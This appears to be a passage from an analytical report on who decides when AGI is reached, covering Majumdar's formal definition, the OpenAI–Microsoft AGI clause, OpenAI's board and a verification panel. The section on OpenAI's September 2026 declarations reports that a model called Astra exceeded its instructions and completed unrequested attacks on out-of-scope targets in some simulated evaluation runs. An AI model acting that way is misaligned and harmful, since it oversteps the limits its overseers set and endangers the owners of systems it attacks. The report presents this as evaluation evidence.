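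So Gallie's idea fits part of the dispute. More evidence could bring people such as Marcus and Chen closer together, but Vannacci probably still wouldn't agree with them. Parties to a contract can avoid the second kind of disagreement by agreeing in the contract to test only what a system does.

### Relative to what?

A mathematical version of the case against a date comes from Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*. Majumdar argues that the statement "this system is AGI" is incomplete until somebody specifies four things:

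- the set of tasks, which Majumdar writes as 𝒯
- the weight of each task, or how likely it is to come up (μ)
- the way of scoring the system's work (Π)
- the budget of computing power, memory, time, attempts and tools (B)

Majumdar then sets nine conditions for AGI. The simplest is breadth:

P[Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ] ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn at random according to μ.

One condition requires system A to have at least a 1 − δ chance of scoring θ or more on a random task within its budget. If θ is 70 points and δ is 5 percent, the system must score 70 or more on tasks that make up at least 95 percent of the total weight. The other conditions cover learning within a task, carrying skills over to new tasks, combining tasks, coping with small changes, pursuing goals, using tools, judging its own chances of success and obeying constraints.

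The proof that AGI is relative is that a system can qualify if all the weight is on a task it does well, but can't if all the weight is on a task it fails. The invented economy described earlier is a milder example.

Majumdar concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are category errors if they don't specify the tasks and the scoring. But once all four things and the pass marks are specified, each system either meets the conditions or doesn't, and the first to meet them does so on a particular date. The result is therefore a good argument for fixing the criterion in advance, but it doesn't rule out a definite moment when AGI is reached.

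Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in task weights can make a system lose its AGI status. The proof shifts weight to tasks that the system fails, and the shift must be larger than δ, the failure rate that the definition allows. With a limit of 5 percent, a system whose current failure rate is zero would keep its breadth unless more than 5 percent of the weight moved. A system with a failure rate of 4 percent could lose it after a shift of just over 1 percent. Very small changes threaten only systems very close to the limit, and a contract could require a safety margin to protect against them.

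### Can a system certify itself?

Majumdar's most striking claim is that no system can certify itself as AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. Rice showed that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can always tell from any given program's code whether that program behaves that way.

To apply Rice's theorem, Majumdar assumes that code can describe both the tasks and the AI systems, and that some systems are AGI while others aren't. The certifying program must also always finish and be right about every system. Even with these assumptions, the proof has a gap. The theorem concerns programs without limits on their resources, but Majumdar's definition gives every system a fixed budget. If there are finitely many tasks and each attempt has a time limit, a tester can in principle run the system on all of them and count the passes,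 though this might take absurdly long.

The theorem would rule out little of practical importance even if the proof worked. It would apply only to a program that had to be right about every possible system, whether that program belonged to an outsider or to the system itself. No program can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, yet engineers often prove that a particular program does. A system could also collect good evidence about itself or a successor without being able to certify all systems infallibly.

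Outside testers need a reliable judgement about one system, and ordinary statistics can provide it. Suppose a criterion allows a failure rate of up to 5 percent, and testers draw 59 tasks at random using weights the parties agreed beforehand. A system that really failed more than 5 percent of the time would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 59. Majumdar's separate theorem about outside observers concerns a judge who must give the right answer for every possible weighting of the tasks, so it doesn't apply to testers who use only one.

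The proof also doesn't apply to a company's judgement of its own product. OpenAI's staff are separate from the system they are judging, so they can test it from the outside like anyone else. They may do it better than others because they know what was in the training data. The objection to letting them decide is that OpenAI may gain from the answer.

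## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft financed OpenAI in exchange for rights to its technology. From July 2019 to April 2026, at least some of those rights would have ended when AGI was reached, so OpenAI had a contractual reason to care when that happened. The companies changed the terms several times. They published summaries of the later versions, but most of what the public knows about the earlier ones comes from press reports and evidence in a lawsuit.

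### "Pre-AGI" technology

OpenAI announced its partnership with Microsoft in a blog post on 22 July 2019. It needed a lot of money for computing power, but thought that building a product to earn it would mean "changing our focus". Willison quotes its plan to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies" instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The phrase implied that the licence would not cover AGI itself, but the passage gave no way to tell when technology stopped being "pre-AGI".

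The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. It is 36 pages long and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short item from The Verge. This is the Charter definition with "system" in the singular. OpenAI also used the singular in its 2024 document about its structure. That wording was at least five years old, though it had looked like a late revision.

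The two companies had therefore made valuable rights depend on a sentence that left open most of the questions that the Charter left open. For example, whether Microsoft kept its licence could have depended on whether work was counted by hours or by wages. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone decided whether it had reached AGI, according to The Decoder.

### The $100 billion threshold

The companies signed another agreement in 2023 but did not publish it. In December 2024, The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That total was about $100 billion, according to the documents.

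Evidence from the trial suggests that most of the $100 billion came from Microsoft's target return. California Insider reported that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board set this target at $92 billion, about seven times the company's $13 billion investment. If the $100 billion included this target, the threshold was close to the amount needed to pay Microsoft its full target return.

On that reading, the threshold worked like a loan condition that lets the lender keep its security until the borrower can repay. Such a threshold protects the investor but does not measure how intelligent or general the system is. It was a sensible request from an investor. When Musk's lawyer remarked that $92 billion was "not bad", Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the lawyer should also write down "zero" or "negative", since Microsoft could have lost its money.

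Microsoft's target was also due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until OpenAI met it. Without inflation, a target of $92 billion would become about $110 billion after one increase and $191 billion after four. It is unclear from public accounts whether the contract tied the AGI threshold to what investors were owed or fixed it at $100 billion. If it was tied to what they were owed, the threshold would have become harder to reach each year for reasons unrelated to AI.

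OpenAI was far from the $100 billion profit threshold when *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’* appeared. The company expected revenue of about $4 billion for 2024, according to the article. Even if all of that had been profit, OpenAI would have needed 25 years at that rate to reach the threshold.

### Is profit a good proxy?

Two hypothetical cases show that a system can be profitable without having general ability, or the reverse. In the first, OpenAI builds a program that only chooses advertisements and earns $100 billion over ten years. The program can't write a letter or learn a new job, but it would pass a test based on profit alone. In the second, OpenAI builds a system that does any office job as well as a skilled worker and gives it away. Most people would call this system AGI, but it would fail the profit test because it would never earn anything.

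The reported wording may exclude the advertising program. "Only when" usually introduces a requirement that may not be sufficient by itself. For example, a person can vote only when she has turned 18, but she may also have to be a citizen. If the 2023 agreement kept the 2019 definition and added a profit requirement, the advertising program wouldn't count as AGI because it doesn't outperform people at most work. Willison took the report to mean that profit had become the whole definition. The text of the agreement would show which reading is right, but it isn't public.

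Because the wording refers to the "ability" to generate $100 billion in profit, a system could also pass if OpenAI chose not to charge for it. But if a rival then gave away an equally good system, OpenAI could no longer charge much for its own, which would lose the ability to generate that profit while remaining just as capable. The first company to build AGI might therefore pass such a test when the second would not necessarily do so.

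The same word, "ability", makes the threshold a forecast. Accountants can work out what a company earned last year from its records, but what a system is able to earn depends on future prices, costs and competitors. Take a system that made $10 billion in profit in its first year:

| What happens next (invented) | Total profit | Does it reach $100 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Profit stays at $10 billion a year | $100 billion after ten years | Yes, in year 10 |
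| Profit grows by 30 percent a year | About $128 billion after six years | Yes, in year 6 |
| Profit stays level for three years, then competition halves it every year | Never more than $40 billion | No |

OpenAI and Microsoft could have agreed on the system's abilities and on every figure in its accounts, and still disagreed about how profitable it would become. Each side would also have had to argue against its usual interests. OpenAI would have claimed that its product was about to become enormously profitable, and Microsoft, its largest investor, would have had to say that it wasn't.

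The companies could have avoided this by requiring profits that OpenAI had already earned. Auditors could then have confirmed the total and the date OpenAI reached it. But the free system would never have qualified under that test, and a commercial one might have qualified only years after it could do the work. The companies apparently chose a threshold that OpenAI could meet earlier but that is much harder to verify.

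### Reports of an early declaration

Reports in 2025 alleged that OpenAI had considered declaring AGI early by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, which would have let it cut its ties with Microsoft. Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* repeats these claims, but they are second-hand, and OpenAI never made such a declaration. Other reports that year said that Microsoft wanted the clause removed. The Decoder describes the clause as a major sticking point in the companies' negotiations.

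A coding agent would have been weak evidence of AGI under the 2019 definition, because programming is only a small part of paid work. It might have been easier to argue that the 2023 profit threshold had been met, because a company could at least claim that one very good coding product would earn $100 billion over its lifetime. So if profit alone was enough, the 2023 threshold could have made an early declaration more plausible, even though it seemed stricter.

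OpenAI could also have gained from the clause without declaring anything. As an invented example, suppose Microsoft expected a declaration to cost it $40 billion and thought there was a one in four chance that a court would uphold it. Microsoft would then have faced an expected loss of up to $10 billion from the clause, and OpenAI could have asked for something in return for removing it. The same reasoning applies to any vague criterion, because neither side can be certain that a declaration would fail.

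### The October 2025 agreement

On 28 October 2025, the companies announced a new agreement as part of OpenAI's restructuring. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent in the new for-profit company, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI (2025) published a summary of the terms but not the contract. Besides adding the verification panel, the companies changed which of Microsoft's rights would end:

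- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last "until Artificial General Intelligence". So would the exclusive right of Azure, its cloud service, to host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, although it would make the payments over a longer period than before.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
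- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including those built after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails".

The last of these terms made a declaration much less risky for Microsoft. Under the earlier arrangement, Microsoft would have lost its privileged access once AGI was declared, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). The Decoder reports that Microsoft had been unable to pursue AGI itself until 2030, so it could have lost OpenAI's newest technology while barred from developing a replacement. Under the new terms, it could work on AGI alone or with others, and would keep OpenAI's models for years whatever the panel decided.

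In the published summary, different terms depended on different events. Revenue sharing and research rights depended on the panel's verification. Exclusivity lasted until AGI, which could mean until AGI was achieved, declared or verified. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI, limits on computing power applied to the resulting models "prior to AGI being declared". Read literally, this wording would have freed Microsoft from the limits once OpenAI declared AGI, even if the panel later rejected the declaration. The full contract may have been more precise, but outsiders couldn't check it.

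The research rights were also unclear. They covered models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use, but not model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or architecture, to which Microsoft had separate rights. Lockwood, in notes on the summary, asks whether Microsoft had both kinds of rights on different terms. On one reading, Microsoft could have used OpenAI's first AGI system through 2032 if OpenAI released it as a product, but would have lost its rights to the system as soon as the panel verified AGI if OpenAI kept it for internal use. On that reading, OpenAI would have had a reason to keep its most capable system to itself.

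### From "unchanged" to absent

OpenAI announced new funding and partners on 27 February 2026, including an investment from Amazon. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said the news did not change the terms of their relationship. Microsoft's copy of the statement includes the words "AGI definition and processes are unchanged".

Outsiders could not check the statement, because neither company had published the definition. The 2019 wording became public only at the trial, after the clause was gone. The statement also compared the contract only with how it stood before that day's deals, so it doesn't show whether the 2023 profit threshold was still in force. The threshold may no longer have applied, because it reportedly depended on a maximum return for early investors, and the October restructuring had given Microsoft a percentage stake in what Fortune called "a more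 traditional for-profit corporation". If the restructuring removed the maximum returns, the companies would have needed a fixed sum or some other test.

Two months later, on 27 April, they changed the agreement again. Under the terms published by Microsoft (2026), Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. They stay at 20 percent of revenue, up to an undisclosed cap, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI. It had been paying OpenAI 20 percent of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, according to The Information, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite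 their deal*.

None of the published terms mentions AGI. Willison inferred from the wording about technological progress that the clause no longer applied, and *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) came to the same conclusion. Exame also wrote that there was no longer a panel or any formal duty for OpenAI to announce AGI. That is probably right, since Brockman said in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract. But the April terms don't mention Microsoft's rights to research methods, which the panel could previously have ended, so the panel could still have some role.

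OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud prompted the April negotiations, according to The Information, as reported in The Decoder. Microsoft worried that the plan might breach the Azure contract, and Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves. The companies said the new terms gave them more clarity, flexibility and predictability. These accounts explain why the companies reopened the agreement, but not why they removed the AGI condition, which they could have kept while allowing sales through Amazon.

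### Who would have gained from a declaration?

The table shows what would have followed if OpenAI had declared AGI and the declaration had stood.

| Period | OpenAI | Microsoft | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | Keeps AGI out of Microsoft's licence | Gets no rights to AGI | OpenAI's announcement and the definition in the 2019 contract |
| 2023 to October 2025 | The same, but reportedly only once its systems can earn about $100 billion | The same, but reportedly not before OpenAI can earn enough to pay its target return | Press reports and trial evidence |
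| October 2025 to April 2026 | Stops sharing revenue and research methods, and may license its technology to others | Loses exclusivity, research rights and revenue, but keeps models and products through 2032 | Published summary |
| Since 27 April 2026 | No gain under the published terms | No loss under the published terms | Published terms |

In the first three periods, declaring AGI would have moved something valuable from Microsoft to OpenAI, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to resist. The strength of these incentives changed with the terms.

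After October 2025, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gave the two companies partly shared interests. For every $100 of revenue, OpenAI paid Microsoft about $20. If the payments had stopped, Microsoft would have lost that $20, but its 27 percent stake would have given it a claim to about $5.40 of the money OpenAI kept. Its net loss would have been about $14.60, ignoring taxes and what OpenAI did with the money. Microsoft would still have preferred the payments to end later, but less strongly than a partner without shares.

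OpenAI also had less to gain from a declaration as time passed. Microsoft would have lost its research rights four years early if the panel had verified AGI at the start of 2027, but only one year early if it had done so at the start of 2030. OpenAI therefore had more reason to push for a doubtful declaration soon than to wait for better evidence.

OpenAI also had reasons not to declare AGI, starting with its dependence on Microsoft. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* cites a CNBC report on a financial document in which OpenAI told investors that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". A spokesperson called the warning a standard legal disclosure. If a declaration had looked opportunistic, the harm from losing Microsoft's cooperation might have outweighed the savings in payments. If the revenue-sharing agreement covered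 payments in both directions, OpenAI would also have lost its share of Azure sales when the panel verified AGI.

Microsoft had one small reason to welcome a declaration of AGI, which would have lifted the limits on computing power for its own AGI work. But those limits were well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of October 2025, so they may not have restricted Microsoft much.

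Since April 2026, the published terms have allowed OpenAI to call a system AGI without taking anything from Microsoft. This gives OpenAI one less motive to make the claim prematurely, but it also takes away Microsoft's reason to challenge such a claim, which was stronger than any other outsider's. Under the old terms, Microsoft had lawyers, technical staff, access to OpenAI's models and a lot of money at stake. It would have had reasons to dispute even a correct declaration, but it would also have looked hard for flaws in a bad one.

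### Amazon's redacted milestone

While Amazon and OpenAI were still negotiating, The Information's *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* suggested that AGI could oblige Amazon to invest its remaining $35 billion in OpenAI. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*.

The final deal includes the reported payments and the reported listing trigger, which makes the report more credible. But the deal's other trigger is the redacted milestone, and the companies could have dropped an AGI condition before signing.

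GeekWire reports that Amazon's commitment to OpenAI expires on 31 December 2028, or earlier if a separate collaboration agreement between the companies ends. If the hidden milestone is AGI, OpenAI would have a reason to get AGI recognised before the commitment expires, at least if it still needed the money.

Amazon might not object if OpenAI announced that it had reached AGI. It would receive shares for its $35 billion, apparently at a price set in February 2026, and it can buy them at any time. If the shares were worth more than that price, Amazon would probably be glad to buy them whether or not OpenAI had reached AGI. A dispute would be likely only if they were worth less.

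By June 2026, the listing condition had not yet required Amazon to invest the remaining money. OpenAI announced its confidential filing that month but said that going public "may be a while", according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. Amazon does not have to pay until after the public filing. If OpenAI doesn't file publicly before the end of 2028, only the undisclosed milestone could require Amazon to invest the rest.

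## The developer and its board as judge

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone decided whether it had reached AGI, and it gave that decision to the board of its nonprofit parent. "The board determines when we've attained AGI," the company wrote on its website, as quoted by Gizmodo. The board could therefore remove a system from Microsoft's licence, without Microsoft's consent, by declaring it AGI.

### The board's power in 2023

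VentureBeat examined this arrangement in November 2023, when the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, ran the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. If the three executives voted together, the outsiders could block them but not outvote them.

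Two lawyers told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide whether AGI has been reached. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle, since corporate law generally expects directors to oversee mission-critical issues. Suzy Fulton, who advises start-ups, pointed out that the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. OpenAI also wanted most of the directors to hold no shares in the company.

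These are good reasons to trust the board more than the executives or Microsoft, but they concern the directors' loyalties. A loyal director may still be unable to tell AGI from a very good program. OpenAI told VentureBeat that the board consulted outside experts, but the company gave the directors only the Charter definition to apply, with no published test.

Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, thought even debating the board's size or diversity was a mistake, because it would legitimise the claim that AGI is possible. This worry about publicity is reasonable, but Microsoft's rights already depended on the board's decision on whether AGI had been reached, so the choice of directors mattered even to people who doubted that AGI could exist.

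### After the restructuring

In October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a duty to pursue a stated mission. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* listed 11 Foundation directors: Altman and ten people OpenAI calls independent, including the chair, Bret Taylor. Only Altman and D'Angelo remained from the six directors of early November 2023.

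OpenAI no longer states on that page who decides whether it has reached AGI. In its summary of the October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI wrote only that AGI would be "declared by OpenAI", which could mean the Foundation's board, the Group's board or Altman. The board's old power to decide may survive in a document with more legal force than a web page, such as the Group's certificate of incorporation or the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

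The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, but this is a limited check because most of the same people sit on both boards. One exception is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and only observes the Group's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, has the same observer role, according to Raj (2026), in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. If the other nine Foundation directors all serve on both boards, as OpenAI planned, then nine of the 11 people reviewing a declaration by the Group's board would have taken part in making it.

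The directors' duties have changed too. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it said that company's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the Charter's aims. Under the plan that OpenAI (2025) announced in May 2025, the new company "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticized the restructuring, stressed "a legally enforceable duty to favor the interests of the public over investors". The change could well affect whether and when a director votes to announce AGI, though it shouldn't affect whether the director thinks a system is AGI, which is a question of fact.

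The Foundation also has money at stake. Its 26 percent of the Group was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, so a declaration that raised the share price by 10 percent would have added $13 billion to the value of its stake. It will also receive more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This money would go to the Foundation, not to its directors, but a director could sincerely believe that a richer Foundation would do more good.

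*OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), which draws on TechCrunch, reports that Kolter's committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model such as Astra. This power is clearer than the power to declare AGI, but using it doesn't require a decision about AGI. The committee could block a dangerous model that nobody considers AGI, or approve a very capable one without saying whether it is AGI.

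### What only the developer can see

The argument for letting a developer judge its own system is that the developer has more access to it than outsiders do. OpenAI's staff know what was in a model's training data and can test the model months before anyone outside can. They can also run it without the safeguards that make the public version refuse some requests, such as those for advanced hacking. An outsider who tests only the public version may underestimate what the model can do.

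The developer can also check how many attempts failed before a demonstration, while a visitor sees only one attempt. In August 2026, for example, 16 of OpenAI's agents divided up a research-level mathematics problem and assembled a possible proof in a demonstration for Time magazine, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). Internal testing sometimes leads to unwelcome conclusions, too. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed the model exceeding its instructions.

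All of this is a good reason to use the developer's evidence, but a weaker reason to let the developer decide whether it has reached AGI. Drug companies run most trials of their own products and know more about them than anyone else, but a regulator decides whether they can sell those products. A developer could similarly give outside judges its logs and an unrestricted model, with staff to explain them. OpenAI wrote in its earlier strategy essay that it was important for efforts like its own to "submit to independent audits" before releasing new systems.

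OpenAI has published figures showing how its models' perplexity has changed, to help develop a shared measure of progress. But the figures come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

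### Altman's forecast for 2026

The demonstration took place during interviews published in Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Time, 26 August 2026). According to Infobae, Altman said that OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of 2026. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) reported this as an estimate that the company would "declare AGI achieved internally" by December. These predictions differ, because Altman could privately conclude that a system is AGI, which would fulfill the forecast Infobae reported, without OpenAI declaring anything.

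Altman also seems to have had a different criterion in mind from the Charter's. He hoped Astra would be OpenAI's first model to invent new things in a meaningful way, which he considers especially close to AGI. A system could meet that criterion by discovering a new theorem and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

In the same interviews, Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, said the company was about 80 percent of the way to AGI. Brockman had given the same figure about four months earlier. The figure is much more likely to be a loose impression than a sign that OpenAI made no progress in between. Infobae likewise describes Chen's figure as an internal estimate, not a scientific measurement.

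OpenAI seems not to have declared that it had reached AGI by the start of December, when the forecast had a month left to run. Brockman said in September that he thought AGI had arrived, but he was speaking for himself. On 30 November he and Altman published proposals for limiting superintelligence, in which OpenAI did not claim to have reached AGI. The next day, Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* reports no claim about AGI from that talk.

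Outsiders would have trouble proving the forecast wrong even after the year ended, because it concerns a system inside OpenAI and the forecaster's own opinion. Altman has also changed his account of OpenAI's progress before. TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes him telling Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. A chief executive can easily take back an interview answer, which is a reason not to treat one as a declaration of AGI.

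### Interests, information and reasons

Under the AGI clause, OpenAI stood to gain if it decided that it had reached AGI. Aguilera Briones compares an AGI criterion set by an interested party to a safety standard written by the company it regulates. People outside the company have good reason to want a second opinion in both cases.

Independent directors could in principle judge whether AGI has been reached, but they depend on management for much of their information. Suppose OpenAI's staff tested a system on 40 kinds of work and it beat professionals at 15 of them. A presentation covering only the ten best results could be accurate and still mislead the board. Directors can ask for the other results only if they know or suspect they exist. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, later said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 from Twitter. A board that learns of a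 product launch this way can't be confident that management would promptly tell it about a system still in the lab.

OpenAI has made no public commitment to publish its board's reasons for declaring AGI. Without those reasons, outsiders couldn't tell whether the directors had weighed jobs by hours or wages, which people they had compared the system with, or whether anyone had voted against. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano says the world should judge OpenAI and its competitors by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He was writing about safety, but the same standard would rule out accepting any board's word that AGI has been reached, including that of the board he joined.

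OpenAI could have limited its discretion by committing to a detailed scale. In June 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had prepared but not published a paper titled "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". One of Wired's sources thought the paper's specific claims about future systems could make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI. That is plausible, because critics could compare a new system with the published levels and point out what it lacked. If the scale stays private, the company can revise it without outsiders noticing.

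The report relied on unnamed sources. Publishing the paper would not have settled the matter unless OpenAI also said which level counted as AGI. Even then, outsiders would have depended on the company to say which level it had reached. When OpenAI's five-level scale became known in 2024, the company placed itself just below the second level. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might still keep its progress quiet and then announce that it had "leapfrog[ged] a level or two".

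### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors on OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave few details. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Sutskever changed sides. Within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo was the only director who had dismissed him and stayed on the board.

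The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the decision last, because OpenAI needed its employees and relied on Microsoft for much of its money and computing power. The directors might have had the same trouble upholding a finding about AGI, depending on who opposed it.

If the executives had wanted to declare AGI and the board had disagreed, the directors would only have had to do nothing, and Microsoft would have supported them. The executives could still have told reporters that AGI had arrived, but Microsoft would have kept its licence. The board would have been in a weaker position if it had found that a system was AGI while the executives wanted to keep working with Microsoft on the old terms. The directors would have been trying to take a valuable licence from the company that supplied OpenAI's computers. Microsoft could again have offered jobs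 to OpenAI's staff, and the directors would probably have struggled to enforce their decision.

The comparison is limited because it rests on a single case, in which the board was judging a person's conduct and had trouble explaining its decision in public. A board judging a system could publish test results, and employees might accept a decision they could check. Many employees also had an immediate financial reason to want Altman back, since OpenAI was planning a share sale that could value it at up to $90 billion. A finding about AGI might have threatened that sale less than Altman's dismissal did, or even made the shares more attractive.

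OpenAI kept the board's legal powers after the crisis. According to Zeff in *OpenAI’s New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman*, guidelines the company released soon afterwards said the new board could still overrule Altman, including on whether to release an AGI system. But the guidelines couldn't make the company less dependent on its staff or on Microsoft.

### Two declarations that OpenAI did make

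In September 2026, OpenAI made two narrower declarations. In one of them, *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The levels come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the framework's April 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

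Under that version, OpenAI's management makes the decision on the advice of an internal safety group, and the board's safety committee oversees the process. So the company also decided this question itself, but it had published the criterion more than a year earlier. The definition still leaves room for judgement about words such as "many" and "well-defended".

Outsiders could check some of the evidence. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the claim that Astra is unusually capable at hacking, but it doesn't confirm the Critical level, because the targets were simulated and the result also reflects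 Astra's tendency to exceed its instructions. The testing shows that a developer can give outsiders access to a model without its safeguards.

The declaration is also more believable because OpenAI gave up sales by making it, limiting Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The label may also have helped advertise the model, but a company that only wanted publicity could have chosen something less likely to attract regulators.

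OpenAI made the other declaration on 6 September, when it said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It had set this goal in October 2025, along with the goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes the company as wanting to define that researcher "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". TechRadar asked at the time what an AI research intern would be. By September 2026, OpenAI had defined it as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

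It is less clear when OpenAI decided it had met this goal. Pachocki was already calling the unreleased Astra the intern in August, according to Latent Space. The September announcement relied on OpenAI's own measurements, which outsiders couldn't repeat because the tasks and records were internal. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. That is compatible with "under human direction", but the definition doesn't limit how much direction an intern may need.

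| | AGI, under the 2023 arrangement | Critical cybersecurity level | Automated research intern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Attacks many well-defended systems without help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Does well-defined research tasks of a few days, under human direction |
| Who decides | The nonprofit's board | Management, with internal advice and board oversight | OpenAI; public accounts name no particular body |
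| What outsiders can check | No declaration to check | Related abilities, if OpenAI gives them access | The released model, but not OpenAI's measurements |
| Main consequence | The system falls outside Microsoft's licence | Tighter safeguards and limited access | No known contractual effect |

The Critical level would be a poor template for an AGI clause in one respect, because a contract that transfers property needs a positive finding, and so a higher standard of proof. In August, before naming Astra as Critical, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. This is enough reason to tighten safeguards, because being too cautious does much less harm than releasing a dangerous model by mistake. But Microsoft would hardly have given up its licence because OpenAI couldn't rule out that a system was AGI.

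OpenAI could make its next research goal, building an automated researcher by March 2028, easier to check. Before the deadline, it could publish the kinds of task the system must do, the pass mark and the amount of human help allowed, while keeping the actual tasks secret so that nobody can train for them.

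## Independent panels and rules written in advance

Even if OpenAI published a threshold for AGI before testing a system, it would still be judging its own result. Independent experts could decide instead, or the parties could agree on a rule so specific that anyone could apply it. OpenAI and Microsoft chose experts in October 2025, while people who bet on AI or forecast its progress have mostly relied on rules.

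### The verification panel

OpenAI and Microsoft published very little about the expert panel that would verify any OpenAI declaration of AGI. They named no members, didn't say who would choose them, and published no definition of AGI for them to apply. They also didn't say whether the experts could test unreleased models, how long they could take, or whether the losing company could appeal. The full contract may have settled some of these points.

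The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that both chief executives had belittled the concept. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Nadella had said that a company awarding itself an AGI milestone was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". Nadella's remark is a fair argument for having a panel. But according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, he and Altman made it clear in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition of AGI for a panel to use. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* was too generous in saying that the deal turned AGI into "a formal, technical milestone", because experts without a published criterion can only add their opinion to OpenAI's.

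The panel was probably a concession to Microsoft. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a Verge article from the same week, reports that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure and could have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not finished restructuring by the end of 2025.

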